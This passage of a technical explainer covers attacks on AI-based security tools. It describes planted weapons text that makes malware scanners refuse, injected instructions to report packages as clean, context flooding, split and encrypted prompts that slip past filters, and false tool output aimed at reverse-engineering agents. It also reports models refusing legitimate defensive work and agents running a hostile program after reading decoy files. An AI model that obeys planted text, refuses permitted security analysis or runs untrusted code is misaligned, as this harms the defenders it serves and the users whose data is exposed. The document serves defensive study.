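findings = list_findings(reply)     # a refusal contains no findings
if findings is empty:
    approve(package)
```

This program correctly approves harmless packages, because the model reports no problems. A refusal also leaves the list of problems empty, so the program approves the package. Its developer wouldn't notice the mistake in testing if the test files never triggered a refusal.

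### The Shai-Hulud sample

Shai-Hulud is a worm that spreads through software packages and steals developers' passwords and access keys. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, describes a sample that the security company JFrog found in a new wave of the worm. The package kept its genuine code as cover and ran a malicious file as soon as anyone installed it. That file unpacked and ran a large block of scrambled code, which a model can recognise as suspicious even without decoding it. Above this block, the attacker put English text that resembled classified documents about weapon systems.

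JFrog gave this file to several models in the ways people normally use them. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every setup, including the chatbot, the programming interface (API) and the coding agent Claude Code. Gemini's guardrail blocked it through the API, but the Gemini chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the scrambled code.

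Gemini's two results show that knowing which model a tool uses isn't enough to predict whether the tool will refuse. A security team that tries a suspicious file in the chatbot could wrongly conclude that its automated scanner, which uses the API, will analyze it too.

Cohen also watched some of the blocked replies as they formed, and saw them begin to mention the scrambled code, and even the planted text, before the guardrail replaced them with a refusal. The models had therefore read the malicious part, and the guardrail discarded a correct but unfinished analysis. The planted text can trigger a guardrail that checks the whole input no matter where it appears in the file. Putting it at the top matters more for a tool that reads a file piece by piece and may stop before it reaches the code.

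JFrog tested one file on one occasion, and Cohen identifies the products but not the model versions. Cohen also reports no test of the same file without the planted text. This leaves some doubt about whether the text caused Claude's refusal, because guardrails sometimes block the analysis of real malware that contains nothing about weapons. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen analysed the file despite the planted text, but their results don't show that Claude would have analysed it without the text.

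Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which all have classifiers that can decline a request. According to the company's current documentation, a blocked reply normally names the policy area involved, such as cyber harm or biological harm. Researchers could now repeat JFrog's test with and without the planted text and compare the stated reasons. JFrog's results can't substitute for such a test, and Cohen expected them to change as companies adjusted their guardrails.

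### The Hades packages

The security company Socket found the same technique in Hades, a variant of the worm adapted for the Python registry PyPI. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that Socket first identified 37 malicious files across 19 packages and then 23 more package versions. Some packages were genuine bioinformatics tools that the attackers had infected, and others imitated the names of popular packages. In the first wave, the malware ran every time Python started.

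The malicious JavaScript file opens with a long comment containing fake system instructions and a request for help producing biological and nuclear weapons, according to Socket's description in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026). In the same broader campaign, another company, StepSecurity, found instructions for the model to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean, so the attackers were evidently willing to accept either a false verdict or no verdict.

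Socket considers the comment a practical trick against simple systems that start by sending the beginning of a file to a language model. It doesn't affect conventional checks, such as rules that search for known patterns or programs that unscramble code. Cohen makes the same point about the npm sample. That package had an installation script even though it supposedly contained only type definitions, which don't need to run anything.

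Socket counted 473 package files on npm and PyPI that the wider family of attacks had affected since 1 June 2026. The count doesn't show how many of these files contained text about weapons, or whether that text got any of them past a scanner.

### GuardBreaker

By August 2026, a group involved in the war in Ukraine had also tried the technique. The security company ESET found it in a script from the early stages of an attack on a Ukrainian target and named it GuardBreaker. The script was meant to download and install MATCHBOIL, a program that brings in further malware and that only the group UAC-0099 uses. It contained a comment that asked for help building a nuclear weapon but had no effect when the script ran.

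UAC-0099 is aligned with Russia and typically attacks transport and energy organisations. In *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, Markovic (2026) adds that the group has previously passed targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

ESET infers that UAC-0099 considered that the target's defences might include an AI system. This fits the group's recent attacks, which also checked whether well-known analysis programs were running on the computer. But ESET does not name any tool that the comment stopped or report testing it on a model. Adding a comment takes an attacker almost no effort, so its presence is only weak evidence that the group had seen the trick work.

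### Refusals that nobody provoked

Defenders also run into refusals when no one has planted anything, because the material they routinely work with looks like an attacker's. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's security team wanted to reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial models blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable.

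The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost, but it reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The refusals therefore didn't prevent a fast investigation, though few organisations could have switched models so easily.

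Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured accidental refusals on a larger scale in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. They analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The models most often refused requests to secure a system's configuration (43.8%) and analyse malware (34.3%), and they refused no requests for log analysis.

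Requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but they sorted existing requests by keyword and didn't compare matched pairs, so some of the difference may come from what the students were asking for. In one published example, a student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Refusing that request isn't obviously a mistake, even though the purpose was training.

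The measured rates also depend on a program that searched replies for typical phrases of refusal. In a check of 200 replies, this program counted 100 refusals, human reviewers counted 70, and the two agreed on 160 replies. Those figures imply that 35 of the program's 100 refusals were false and that it missed five among the other 100 replies. If the same error rates hold for all the conversations, a measured rate $m$ corresponds to a true rate of

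$$r = 0.65\,m + 0.05\,(1-m).$$

The overall rate then rises only from 12.2% to 12.3%, but it becomes 23.3% for replies with security vocabulary and 11.7% for those without. The ratio between the two falls from 2.72 to about 2.0. This correction is rough because the 200 replies contained far more refusals than the full set and the errors may differ between groups. It suggests that the vocabulary effect is real but smaller than the uncorrected ratio indicates.

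The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models associate such statements with jailbreaks, in which people often falsely claim to be security researchers. When the team removed the statements from refused requests and tried again, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of those requests might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, so the change in wording may not explain the whole drop.

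The paper's most striking figure is a 50.0% refusal rate for requests that used security vocabulary and mentioned authorisation. Judging by the published percentages, that rate is based on only about ten conversations.

All three models date from 2024, and the students typed their requests, which differs from a tool submitting files. But the problem persists in newer models. SC Media quotes a practitioner, Krell of Suzu Labs, who still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because the guardrails of later models increasingly block the analysis of attack code. Cisco Talos tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings and found that higher reasoning settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked replies.

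### Who should set the guardrails?

Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* argues that guardrails meant for the general public put defenders at a disadvantage. A refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand, while an attacker can choose an open-weight model with few restrictions. Cisco Talos wants to keep safeguards but let each organisation choose its own, according to the threats it faces, and lift particular ones temporarily when someone with authority approves.

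An organisation could do this by running its own model, though the hardware is expensive and few security teams have the expertise. It could also keep using a commercial model and automatically send refused requests to a less restricted model it controls. Cisco Talos warns that the two models may interpret the same prompt differently. Its most speculative proposal is a model that the companies in an industry fund and govern together.

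Unlike an individual security team, a model provider serves attackers as well as defenders, and a request to explain how an attack works can look the same from either. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic classes malware reverse engineering and incident response as benign. But it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some benign requests, because a wider safety margin catches more harmful ones. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. One person at an AI security startup, quoted in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, supports starting with strict guardrails and relaxing them over time.

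The disagreement depends largely on how much better the restricted models are. If attackers can get nearly the same help from an open-weight model, a strict guardrail slows defenders and prevents little harm. If the leading commercial models are considerably better at finding and exploiting flaws, the guardrail denies attackers help they can't easily get elsewhere. Cisco Talos says that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but that the newest commercial models are better at hacking. Despite its own experience, Hugging Face says the incident isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

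Providers offer vetted access as a compromise. OpenAI has a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic expanded its own to three levels of access in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved organisations models with fewer blocks on security work. Applicants must describe that work and meet security requirements. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, which is too slow for anyone who applies during an attack. Cisco has benefited from this kind of arrangement, and its *Shields up* mentions work with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

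Anthropic's programme lets approved organisations use the models on their own code and systems, and companies whose staff do security work for customers can apply for permission. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that customers operate themselves, such as scanners.

Vetted access also works better against accidental refusals than provoked ones, because an attacker can choose any subject that still triggers a refusal. The programme relaxes restrictions on security work, but the attackers in these cases wrote about nuclear and biological weapons, and nothing in Anthropic's description of the programme suggests that it relaxes restrictions on those subjects.

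### Handling a missing verdict

Operators can prevent the worst outcome without settling this dispute. Cohen and ESET both advise treating a refusal as an unfinished check that calls for further analysis. The simplest rule is to approve an item only if the tool returns a complete reply with an explicit benign verdict. Everything else, including an empty reply, an error or a polite paragraph of refusal, leaves the item on hold until another kind of check or a person has examined it:

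```
if reply is complete and reply.verdict == "benign":
    continue_normal_checks(package)
else:
    hold_and_escalate(package)
```

According to Anthropic, when a classifier stops one of the agents the company hosts, the agent's turn ends and its session goes idle. Unless the surrounding software checks for this, an investigation can stop partway through without anyone noticing.

Trying another model after a refusal is often sensible, and Anthropic's API can now do this automatically. In a security tool, however, this lets planted text influence which model analyzes the file, and the replacement may be less capable. The response includes the name of the model that produced it, so the tool can record the switch and require a further check before accepting a benign verdict.

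The reason for a refusal can be useful evidence. A package for formatting dates would not normally trigger a filter for biological weapons, so if one does, an analyst should find out why. This evidence is weaker for the bioinformatics packages that Hades infected, since Anthropic warns that legitimate life-science work can also trigger that filter.

Some refusals come from the tool's own design. Anthropic's newer models may decline a request for their internal reasoning, and a field called "reasoning" in the required output can be enough to trigger a refusal. Security tools often ask models to explain their reasoning. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation or the supporting evidence instead.

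Escalating refusals gives people more to review, which attackers can exploit. If a model refused 1% of Datadog's nearly 10,000 weekly code changes, people would have about 100 more to review each week. An attacker could add to that work by submitting many files that provoke refusals. Conventional checks can handle some of these files before they reach a person, as they could with the Shai-Hulud sample. Cisco Talos also recommends measuring how often a model refuses, which would give operators a baseline. A sudden rise might mean that an attacker is provoking refusals, or only that the provider has changed its guardrails.

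## Overlong, split and encoded input

A rule that holds every item without an explicit benign verdict catches refusals and empty replies, but not a benign verdict on a file that the model has read only in part. That verdict is complete and correctly formatted, and it may be correct about the part the model received.

### Files that don't fit

According to *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026), context windows often hold between 200,000 and 1,000,000 tokens, including the system prompt. A file's length in characters is a poor guide to its length in tokens, because models break unfamiliar strings into many small pieces. For example, a one-line program that prints "Hello World!" grows from 6 tokens to 790 after a standard tool for disguising code rewrites it.

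An attacker can also hide malicious code behind text that does nothing. Suppose a file starts with a comment that repeats a five-token phrase 50,000 times, followed by 2,000 tokens of malicious code. The repeated phrases take up 250,000 tokens, so a tool that reads from the top with a 200,000-token window will fill the window before it reaches the code. The computer that runs the file ignores the comment and runs the code. At 25 characters per phrase, the padding adds only 1.25 megabytes to the file.

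The tool's developer has to decide what happens to such a file.

| What the tool does | Result in this example | What it can miss in other files |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the file | Reads nothing | Everything |
| Cuts it off at the limit | Reads only padding | Anything after the cut |
| Samples 20 random blocks of 1,000 tokens | Misses the code about 85% of the time | Any short passage in a long file |
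| Divides it into chunks and judges each one | Reads the code | Behaviour spread over several chunks, such as collecting passwords in one and sending them away in another |
| Summarises it in stages | Reads the code, but later stages see only what the first summary mentioned | Details that look unimportant until the model sees them together |

The 85% is the chance that neither of the two blocks with malicious code is among the 20 sampled from the file's 252:

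$$\frac{232}{252}\times\frac{231}{251}\approx 0.85.$$

A tool can improve on random sampling by choosing the parts that look most suspicious, but the attacker can influence that choice too. *CodeSentinel* (2026) presents a defence that searches code for planted triggers, concentrating on the parts a language model would be least likely to predict. One simulated attacker added unusual but harmless code to divert the search. Another adjusted the code around the trigger to make it less surprising, which lowered the defence's score from 0.82 to 0.66.

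### Padded packages on npm

ESET mentions a case of flooding on npm, in which a package's main JavaScript file repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times before a malicious script, apparently to use up the model's context window.

Socket described a similar package in *npm Package Uses Prompt Injection and Token Flooding to Disrupt AI Malware Scanners* (2026). The package's huge main file combined repetitive comments with fake override commands, text on forbidden subjects and code disguised in several stages, according to Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026), which condenses Socket's posts. ESET doesn't name its package, so ESET and Socket may be describing the same one.

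Neither account names a scanner that failed. Socket considered its package a potential test of AI scanners, and Plushcap says the package may have been closer to protest or trolling than to a serious attack. Even a tool that read only the padding wouldn't necessarily classify the file as benign, because ordinary programs don't contain thousands of copies of a compliment. In Cloudflare's tests, 1,000 repeated notices led the strongest models to flag more malicious scripts.

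### How often large files go unread

There is better evidence that ordinary large files escape analysis. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, who work at Socket, collected 4,884 JavaScript files from npm packages published between January 2025 and July 2026, half of them malicious. They focused on the 512 files with more than 25,000 tokens, of which 166 were malicious. They tested a detector that makes a single request to a model and a three-stage detector based on a commercial scanner, running each with GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

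The detectors did at least some analysis on between 69.1% and 85.7% of the large files, depending on the detector and model. The researchers counted unread files as benign because people couldn't check them all at npm's scale. By that rule, the detectors missed between 28.3% and 40.4% of the malicious files, including those that a model read but misjudged.

Most of these files may not have been padded on purpose. Programmers routinely bundle their own code with the libraries it uses, which can produce a file of several megabytes. Disguising malicious code also makes files larger, whether or not the author intends it. On 4 June 2026, attackers compromised ai-sdk-ollama, a package with more than 100,000 weekly downloads. They stored their code as a list of 1,338,787 numbers, which the program turned back into code when it ran. The file was 4.5 megabytes, far too large for many models.

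### Length and position inside the window

A model may also overlook something in text that fits in its context window. Most measurements of this come from research on finding vulnerabilities in code, which began with models that had very small windows.

*Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined 15 papers on vulnerability detection, eight of which used at least one model limited to 512 tokens or fewer. Many of the vulnerable functions it measured were too long for these papers' context windows, so truncation could remove the flaw itself. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) notes that a vulnerable function and a safe one can look identical after truncation. A model trained on such pairs receives opposite labels for the same text.

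A larger window helps in these cases. In *Data and Context Matter* (2025), doubling the input length of UniXcoder-Base, a small code model, from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised its F1 score from 84.68% to 94.23%. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of flaws found:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Even when the relevant code fits in the input, additional text can make flaws harder to find. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) tested models, including Llama 3, on files of up to about 30,000 characters with known flaws placed at different positions. The models found fewer flaws in larger files, but the flaw's position mattered more than file size. They were most likely to miss flaws near the end. This part of the study used only 15 vulnerable files, though the researchers repeated it five times with each model.

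*Trace Gadgets* (2025) reports a similar effect on a different task. The researchers asked models to predict a function's output and added unrelated functions to the prompt. Accuracy fell as the prompt grew, especially for smaller models.

*SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, found by contrast that within single functions, the position of a flaw made no significant difference and models did better on longer functions. The results are compatible if the kind of added text matters. More lines in the same function may help explain the flaw, while unrelated functions only distract from it. An attacker's padding is more like the unrelated functions.

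None of these tests came close to 200,000 tokens, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. *DITTO* (2026) provides more recent evidence that is encouraging but slight. It describes a scanner for AI models saved as pickle files, a Python format that can run code when loaded. In preliminary tests, the scanner found a malicious operation hidden among more than 800 harmless ones that were also relevant to security. The scanner shortens its input first, but for the most complex models the shortened input can still reach about 195,000 tokens.

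### When the filter and the model read different text

Many systems put a small, cheap filter in front of the main model to catch planted instructions. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter from Meta, reads 512 tokens at a time, whereas GPT-5.1 can take in 400,000. The filter therefore has to work through a long text in chunks. A common rule is to give each chunk $j$ a risk score $s_j$ and block the text if

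$$\max_j s_j>\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the alarm threshold. If an instruction is spread thinly enough, every chunk stays below the threshold, although the main model receives the whole instruction.

*Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that split instructions in long prompts got past filters from Meta and IBM in every attempt under some conditions, even when the chunks overlapped. Gemini 3 Pro and two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Dolphin-2.9.3, could still reassemble the split text well enough to work out its intent. But a model that recognises a planted instruction doesn't have to follow it, and in an AI security tool it might report the instruction as evidence of an attack.

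Short records can have the same weakness. An attacker could put part of a sentence in the username of a failed login and the rest in the browser name. A filter that checks each field separately would treat both fragments as harmless, and the tool would then join them in one prompt. Pandey and Bhujang planted text in only one field of each log entry, so they did not test their phrase filter against split text.

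An attacker can encode a whole instruction so that the filter receives a meaningless string, which the main model or one of its tools later decodes. In August 2026, Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa demonstrated this with encrypted instructions on web pages. Arntz (2026) explains in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* that the AI assistants decrypted the text with their own code tools after the initial safety checks, and could then wrongly treat it as trustworthy internal information.

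When a user asked xAI's Grok to summarise such a page, the attack could steal the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history. The attack also made Google's Gemini write content that it normally refuses to produce. Adversa had told xAI about the flaw in June, but Arntz reported on 25 August that the company had taken no action. Google had improved Gemini's protection without fully fixing the flaw.

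Neither assistant is an AI security tool. Malware authors hide their code in the same way, so a malware analyst often needs to decrypt it, whereas a summariser rarely needs to decrypt anything. A security tool therefore can't simply refuse to decode what it finds.

These attacks all work because the filter doesn't check the same text that the main model acts on. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) gives the researchers' explanation for Grok, that guardrails usually scan input without decrypting it. The images that reveal text only when shrunk exploit a similar mismatch. Flooding a malware scanner creates a later mismatch, between the model that judges the file and the computer that runs it.

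The filter should therefore check text in the form the main model will receive, after the tool has joined the fields and decoded the strings. If the model can decode text while it works, the filter also has to check the decoding tool's output. Each additional check takes time, and the attacker chooses how many layers of encoding to use. CASHEWS, the program that Noirot Ferrand and colleagues built to prepare code for analysis, stops decoding after 20 rounds. It also failed to decode one malicious file because its author had compressed the code before encoding it.

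### The cost of reading more

A size limit is the simplest defence. The tool sends any file above the limit for another kind of check instead of clearing it. But size is a poor sign of malice. In Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' data, about 14% of harmless files had more than 25,000 tokens, compared with 7% of malicious ones. Harmless packages also vastly outnumber malicious ones on npm, so nearly all the files a limit stopped would be harmless.

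Overlapping chunks ensure that any passage no longer than the overlap appears whole in at least one chunk. If each chunk has $L$ tokens and shares $o$ of them with the next, the tool processes about $L/(L-o)$ times as many tokens as without overlap. An overlap of half a chunk doubles the number of tokens but doesn't bring together pieces that are more than one chunk apart.

The operator could lower the alarm threshold to catch weaker signs, but false alarms add up over a long file. A harmless file of 252,000 tokens makes 493 chunks of 512 tokens. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

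$$1-0.99^{493}\approx 99.3\%.$$

Removing repetition works well against crude flooding. An ordinary program can replace 50,000 copies of a phrase with one copy and a count, and the count is itself useful evidence. This method does not help against varied padding, such as genuine library code.

CASHEWS shortens code in more ways. It decodes disguised strings, separates bundled modules, and removes code that seems unable to affect sensitive operations such as sending data. It then abbreviates long names and values, noting how much it left out of the longest values. If the file is still too large, the detector receives only the three pieces with the most sensitive operations. The table shows the results for the single-request detector on the 512 large files.

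| Model | Input | Files analysed | Malicious files missed | False alarms | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Original | 69.5% | 36.7% | 1.2% | 1.63 |
| | Shortened | 78.5% | 27.7% | 1.2% | 1.53 |
| | Shortened, or top three pieces | 100% | 21.1% | 2.9% | 2.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original | 69.7% | 34.9% | 0.0% | 6.26 |
| | Shortened | 78.5% | 26.5% | 0.0% | 5.78 |
| | Shortened, or top three pieces | 100% | 19.3% | 0.0% | 12.07 |
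| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Original | 69.7% | 34.3% | 0.0% | 4.67 |
| | Shortened | 78.5% | 24.1% | 0.3% | 4.34 |
| | Shortened, or top three pieces | 100% | 15.7% | 0.9% | 9.34 |

With DeepSeek V4 Flash, missed malicious files fell from 57 to 26. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues put the net saving from shortening large files at 34.6%, but analysing previously skipped files costs extra, and the bill for GPT-5.6 Luna nearly doubled. Preparing a large file took a median of 30 seconds.

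The 100% also includes files that the model only partly read. A file counts as analysed once the model has read three pieces of it, and one file in the set had 2,840 modules. The researchers found that the detector missed malicious code because the piece containing it ranked fourth.

Shortening a file that would have fitted anyway can make detection worse. On all 4,884 files, most of them small, the three-stage detector with GPT-5.6 Luna missed 9.5% of the malware in its original form and 13.1% after CASHEWS had processed it. An attacker who knows how CASHEWS works could also place malicious code where it is likely to cut, or use a sensitive operation that it doesn't recognise. However, abbreviating long strings can break up planted instructions, though the researchers didn't measure how well this works.

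Whichever method a tool uses, it can keep a record of what the model didn't read. For the padded file, the record might look like this:

```
file:                      index.js, 252,000 tokens
read:                      tokens 1 to 195,000
not read:                  tokens 195,001 to 252,000 (window full)
verdict on the part read:  benign
verdict on the file:       none
```

The program that acts on the verdict can then hold the file because part of it is unread, even if the model answered "benign". Pattern rules and string extraction have no context window, so these conventional checks can cover some of what the model didn't read. The remaining files need another model or a person. In the full set of 4,884 files, between 1.5% and 3.3% went unread in their original form.

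## Analysis agents that use tools

An analysis agent runs a tool, reads the output and chooses what to examine next, rather than relying on one fixed extract of a file. This lets it work through a program far too large for a single prompt. But each output exposes the model to more of the attacker's text, which can influence the agent's next action as well as its verdict.

### How a reverse-engineering agent works

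Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. An analyst usually starts with a decompiler, which translates machine code into code that resembles an ordinary programming language. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (Crawford, Phillips and McClure, 2026) describes an agent that automates this work. The agent uses Ghidra as its decompiler, GhidraMCP to let a language model call Ghidra's functions, and Cline to pass messages between the model and the tools.

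When an analyst asks what a program does, the model requests the decompiled code of the main function, where the author's code normally starts. Cline runs the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model may then request another function or a list of the program's text strings, and it continues until it has enough information to write a report. The model retains nothing between steps, so Cline sends it the whole conversation each time, including earlier requests and results.

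Compiling source code removes its comments but keeps the text that the program uses. Crawford and colleagues added a string of such text to each of four small programs. Like the fabricated failures in macOS.Gaslight, the string was written to look like output from the agent's tools, in this case a corrected decompiler result for a different program. When the agent used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it described the false program every time. For example, it reported that a program that prints "Hello, World!" prints Fibonacci numbers.

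The same four files also fooled GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, although the researchers had tuned the text only on Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-120B ran a tool that found the real "Hello, World!" message but did not account for the message in its conclusion. The attack is limited because Ghidra cuts off strings after 2,048 characters, so the false program has to be simple. A person reading the code would also easily notice such a long string.

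### Searching tool output for planted text

Crawford and McClure (2026) describe a follow-up with 20 programs in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*. They tried to catch the text before it reached the model, first by searching for imitation chat markers. Changing the bracket style hid all 20 programs from this search but also weakened the attack. The number of programs on which the attack succeeded fell from 20 to 8 with Qwen3-8B and from 13 to 10 with GPT-OSS-120B.

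The researchers then trained an injection detector on examples of tool output. It flagged all 20 programs when it read the list of strings in each one, but only 15 of the 24 functions that contained planted text when it read decompiled code. Checking only the string list still isn't enough, because an attacker can store text in a form that the list leaves out but the decompiler shows. Of 20 attacks that did this, 18 fooled the agent.

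Adaptive attacks also worked when the detector saw the text. An automated search that adjusted the wording according to the detector's score found a successful attack for all 20 programs when the detector read string lists, and for 13 of 20 when it read decompiled code. This attacker had access to the detector's scores and the model's internal probabilities, which real malware writers would often lack. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because the published scores are consistent with a test set of only 41 tool outputs, with one false alarm among 36 harmless ones.

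### How planted text gains standing

A detector judges whether text looks like an attack. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, looks instead at what the agent does with the text. A decompiler that shows a planted string has done its job correctly. The mistake comes later, when the agent gives the string a standing that it hasn't earned:

- **As an instruction.** A string says that network checks are unnecessary, and the agent skips them as if the analyst had said so.
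- **As proof of a claim.** A string names an ability, such as stealing passwords, and the report lists that ability as confirmed although no code carries it out.
- **As a trusted note.** The agent saves a guess, and in a later session it treats the guess as an established finding.

To measure these errors, Santos-Grueiro wrote small, harmless Linux programs in matching versions. The clean and adversarial versions behaved identically in a fixed set of checks, but the adversarial version contained planted text.

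An exploratory stage with 30 programs, four models and 11,520 model calls found no clear effect. Without special protection, the models accepted the planted instruction, claim or note in 38 of 480 adversarial cases. In matched pairs of clean and adversarial programs, the acceptance rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for the adversarial ones (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 9.6). Santos-Grueiro also didn't define exactly what counted as acceptance until after collecting the answers. For the next stage, he used 20 new programs and two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and fixed the rules in advance.

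### A permission check outside the model

In this stage, the planted text was meant to make the agent propose an unsafe use of a tool. When the program's text was mixed into the prompt, the models proposed unsafe uses in 35 of 40 adversarial cases and in none of the 40 clean ones. Presenting the text only as data, separate from the analyst's instructions, reduced the 35 cases to 15.

An ordinary program then decided whether to allow each proposed action. The model had to name the tool, its settings, the purpose and the evidence behind the request. The program checked each request against a list of allowed operations, the analyst's permissions and limits on resources. It denied all 15 unsafe proposals and allowed the matching request from the analyst in all 40 cases.

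The fall from 35 to 15 depends on how these models responded to these texts, so it could differ with other models or texts. The permission check, by contrast, follows fixed rules, so it will deny a forbidden operation however persuasive the text is. But it won't stop a harmful operation that the list of permissions allows, and planted text can still steer the agent towards an allowed but useless tool.

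A request can pass the check and still result in a poor analysis. The check allowed all 40 of the analyst's requests, but the models met the study's standard for a successful analysis in only 8 of them.

In a later test, the same two models received planted text through the output of real analysis tools and could act over two turns. They made no unsafe proposals in 32 sessions, so there were none for the permission check to deny. The rate of 35 in 40 therefore isn't an estimate for working agents either.

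### One string shown by three tools

Analysts often compare several tools because each can make mistakes. Agreement between tools shows that they read the program correctly, but it doesn't show that what they read is true:

```
Claim: the program can steal saved passwords

record   tool     what it shows          origin
1        Ghidra   a string saying so     location A
2        r2pipe   the same string        location A
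3        angr     the same string        location A

records: 3        origins: 1
```

Suppose one such record triples the odds of the claim. Three independent records would multiply the odds by $3^3 = 27$, but three copies of one record multiply them by only 3. An agent that treats the copies as independent mistakes repetition for corroboration. If the attacker wrote the string, even a factor of 3 is too high.

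Santos-Grueiro tested this with 16 further programs and the same two models. Ghidra, r2pipe and angr examined each program, and the models wrote reports that cited a record for each claim. Two gates, ordinary programs outside the model, then determined which claims to accept as confirmed. One gate checked that the cited records were of a suitable kind and counted them. The other applied the same rule but grouped records by origin before counting. Both gates checked the same reports, so the models' wording can't explain any difference in the gates' results.

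| Report and claim | Accepted when counting records | Accepted when grouping by origin |
|---|---|---|
| Three tools, false claim with planted text | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Three tools, true claim | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Three tools, false claim in a clean program | 6 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| One tool, false claim with planted text | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| One tool, true claim | 30 of 48 | 30 of 48 |

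Reports based on one tool never contained enough apparent support for the false claim, but they also failed to establish many true ones. An operator therefore has good reason to keep all three tools and correct how records are counted. Results were similar in the 20-program stage, where the gate that counted records accepted 23 of 40 false claims, the gate that grouped them accepted none, and both accepted all 40 true claims.

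Grouping doesn't remove errors that have another cause. Both gates accepted the false claim in six clean cases, where no planted text was involved.

Grouping also requires more than comparing locations. In half of the 32 false cases, the three records pointed to different places in the program, but the tools' output came from a common source. A gate that compared only locations accepted all 16 of these claims. It rejected them once it could also check a stored history of how each record was produced. The tool has to keep this history outside the model, and the gate can't detect connections missing from it.

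A rejected claim could still reach the analyst. In all 32 false cases, the model had repeated the claim in a free-text part of its answer that the gate didn't control. Santos-Grueiro therefore added a program that writes the final report only from claims the gate has judged.

### The stored-note test and other limits

The safeguard for stored notes preserved every note's status, but it never had to block an unjustified upgrade, so the test doesn't show whether it works. In 8 of 16 cases, a model tried to save an unproven claim as confirmed, but the evidence gate reduced it to a hypothesis before storage. When the models later retrieved the notes without new evidence, neither tried to turn a hypothesis into a confirmed finding, even when the note's status appeared only as ordinary text.

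The study tested false claims that harmless programs had dangerous abilities. Such claims could waste an analyst's time or lead to a wrong accusation, but most malware authors want their programs to look harmless. Repeated false evidence that malware is harmless might mislead an agent in the same way, though the study didn't test this. The study also used synthetic programs and gave the agents a small, fixed set of tools, so results could differ for real malware and long, open-ended investigations.

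### Decoy files that support each other

AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes false corroboration in two widely used products. The institute asked Anthropic's Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5) to test the security of a Python library. The researchers had added a hostile program to the library, along with harmless source code that the program appeared to come from and documentation that presented the program as part of a security check.

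The agents inspected these files, concluded that the program was safe and ran it. Both products were in a mode where a classifier approves most commands, so nobody had to confirm the decision. In some runs, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match the source code, and Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files weren't in the original library, but they still ran the program.

The agent needed to track who wrote each piece of evidence as well as where it was, since one attacker could have written all the files. Grouping evidence by location alone wouldn't have helped, because the files were separate.

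The institute says the attack worked repeatedly but gives no success rate. It recommends that agents able to run code not read untrusted material, which would rule out much automated malware analysis. Its experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that an agent's own inspection of an unknown program isn't enough reason to run it on a machine that holds anything valuable. The institute also doubts that isolated environments are reliable barriers, because researchers have found flaws in them. Its own attack didn't try to escape from one.

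### Reviewers that exposed secrets

Software projects use build systems to test, package and publish code automatically. On GitHub, a file called a workflow defines each job and the event that starts it, such as a new pull request (a proposed code change) or a new issue (a bug report or request). Some workflows now run an AI model to review the code or sort the issues. The model reads text from strangers while the job has access keys for the project or for paid services.

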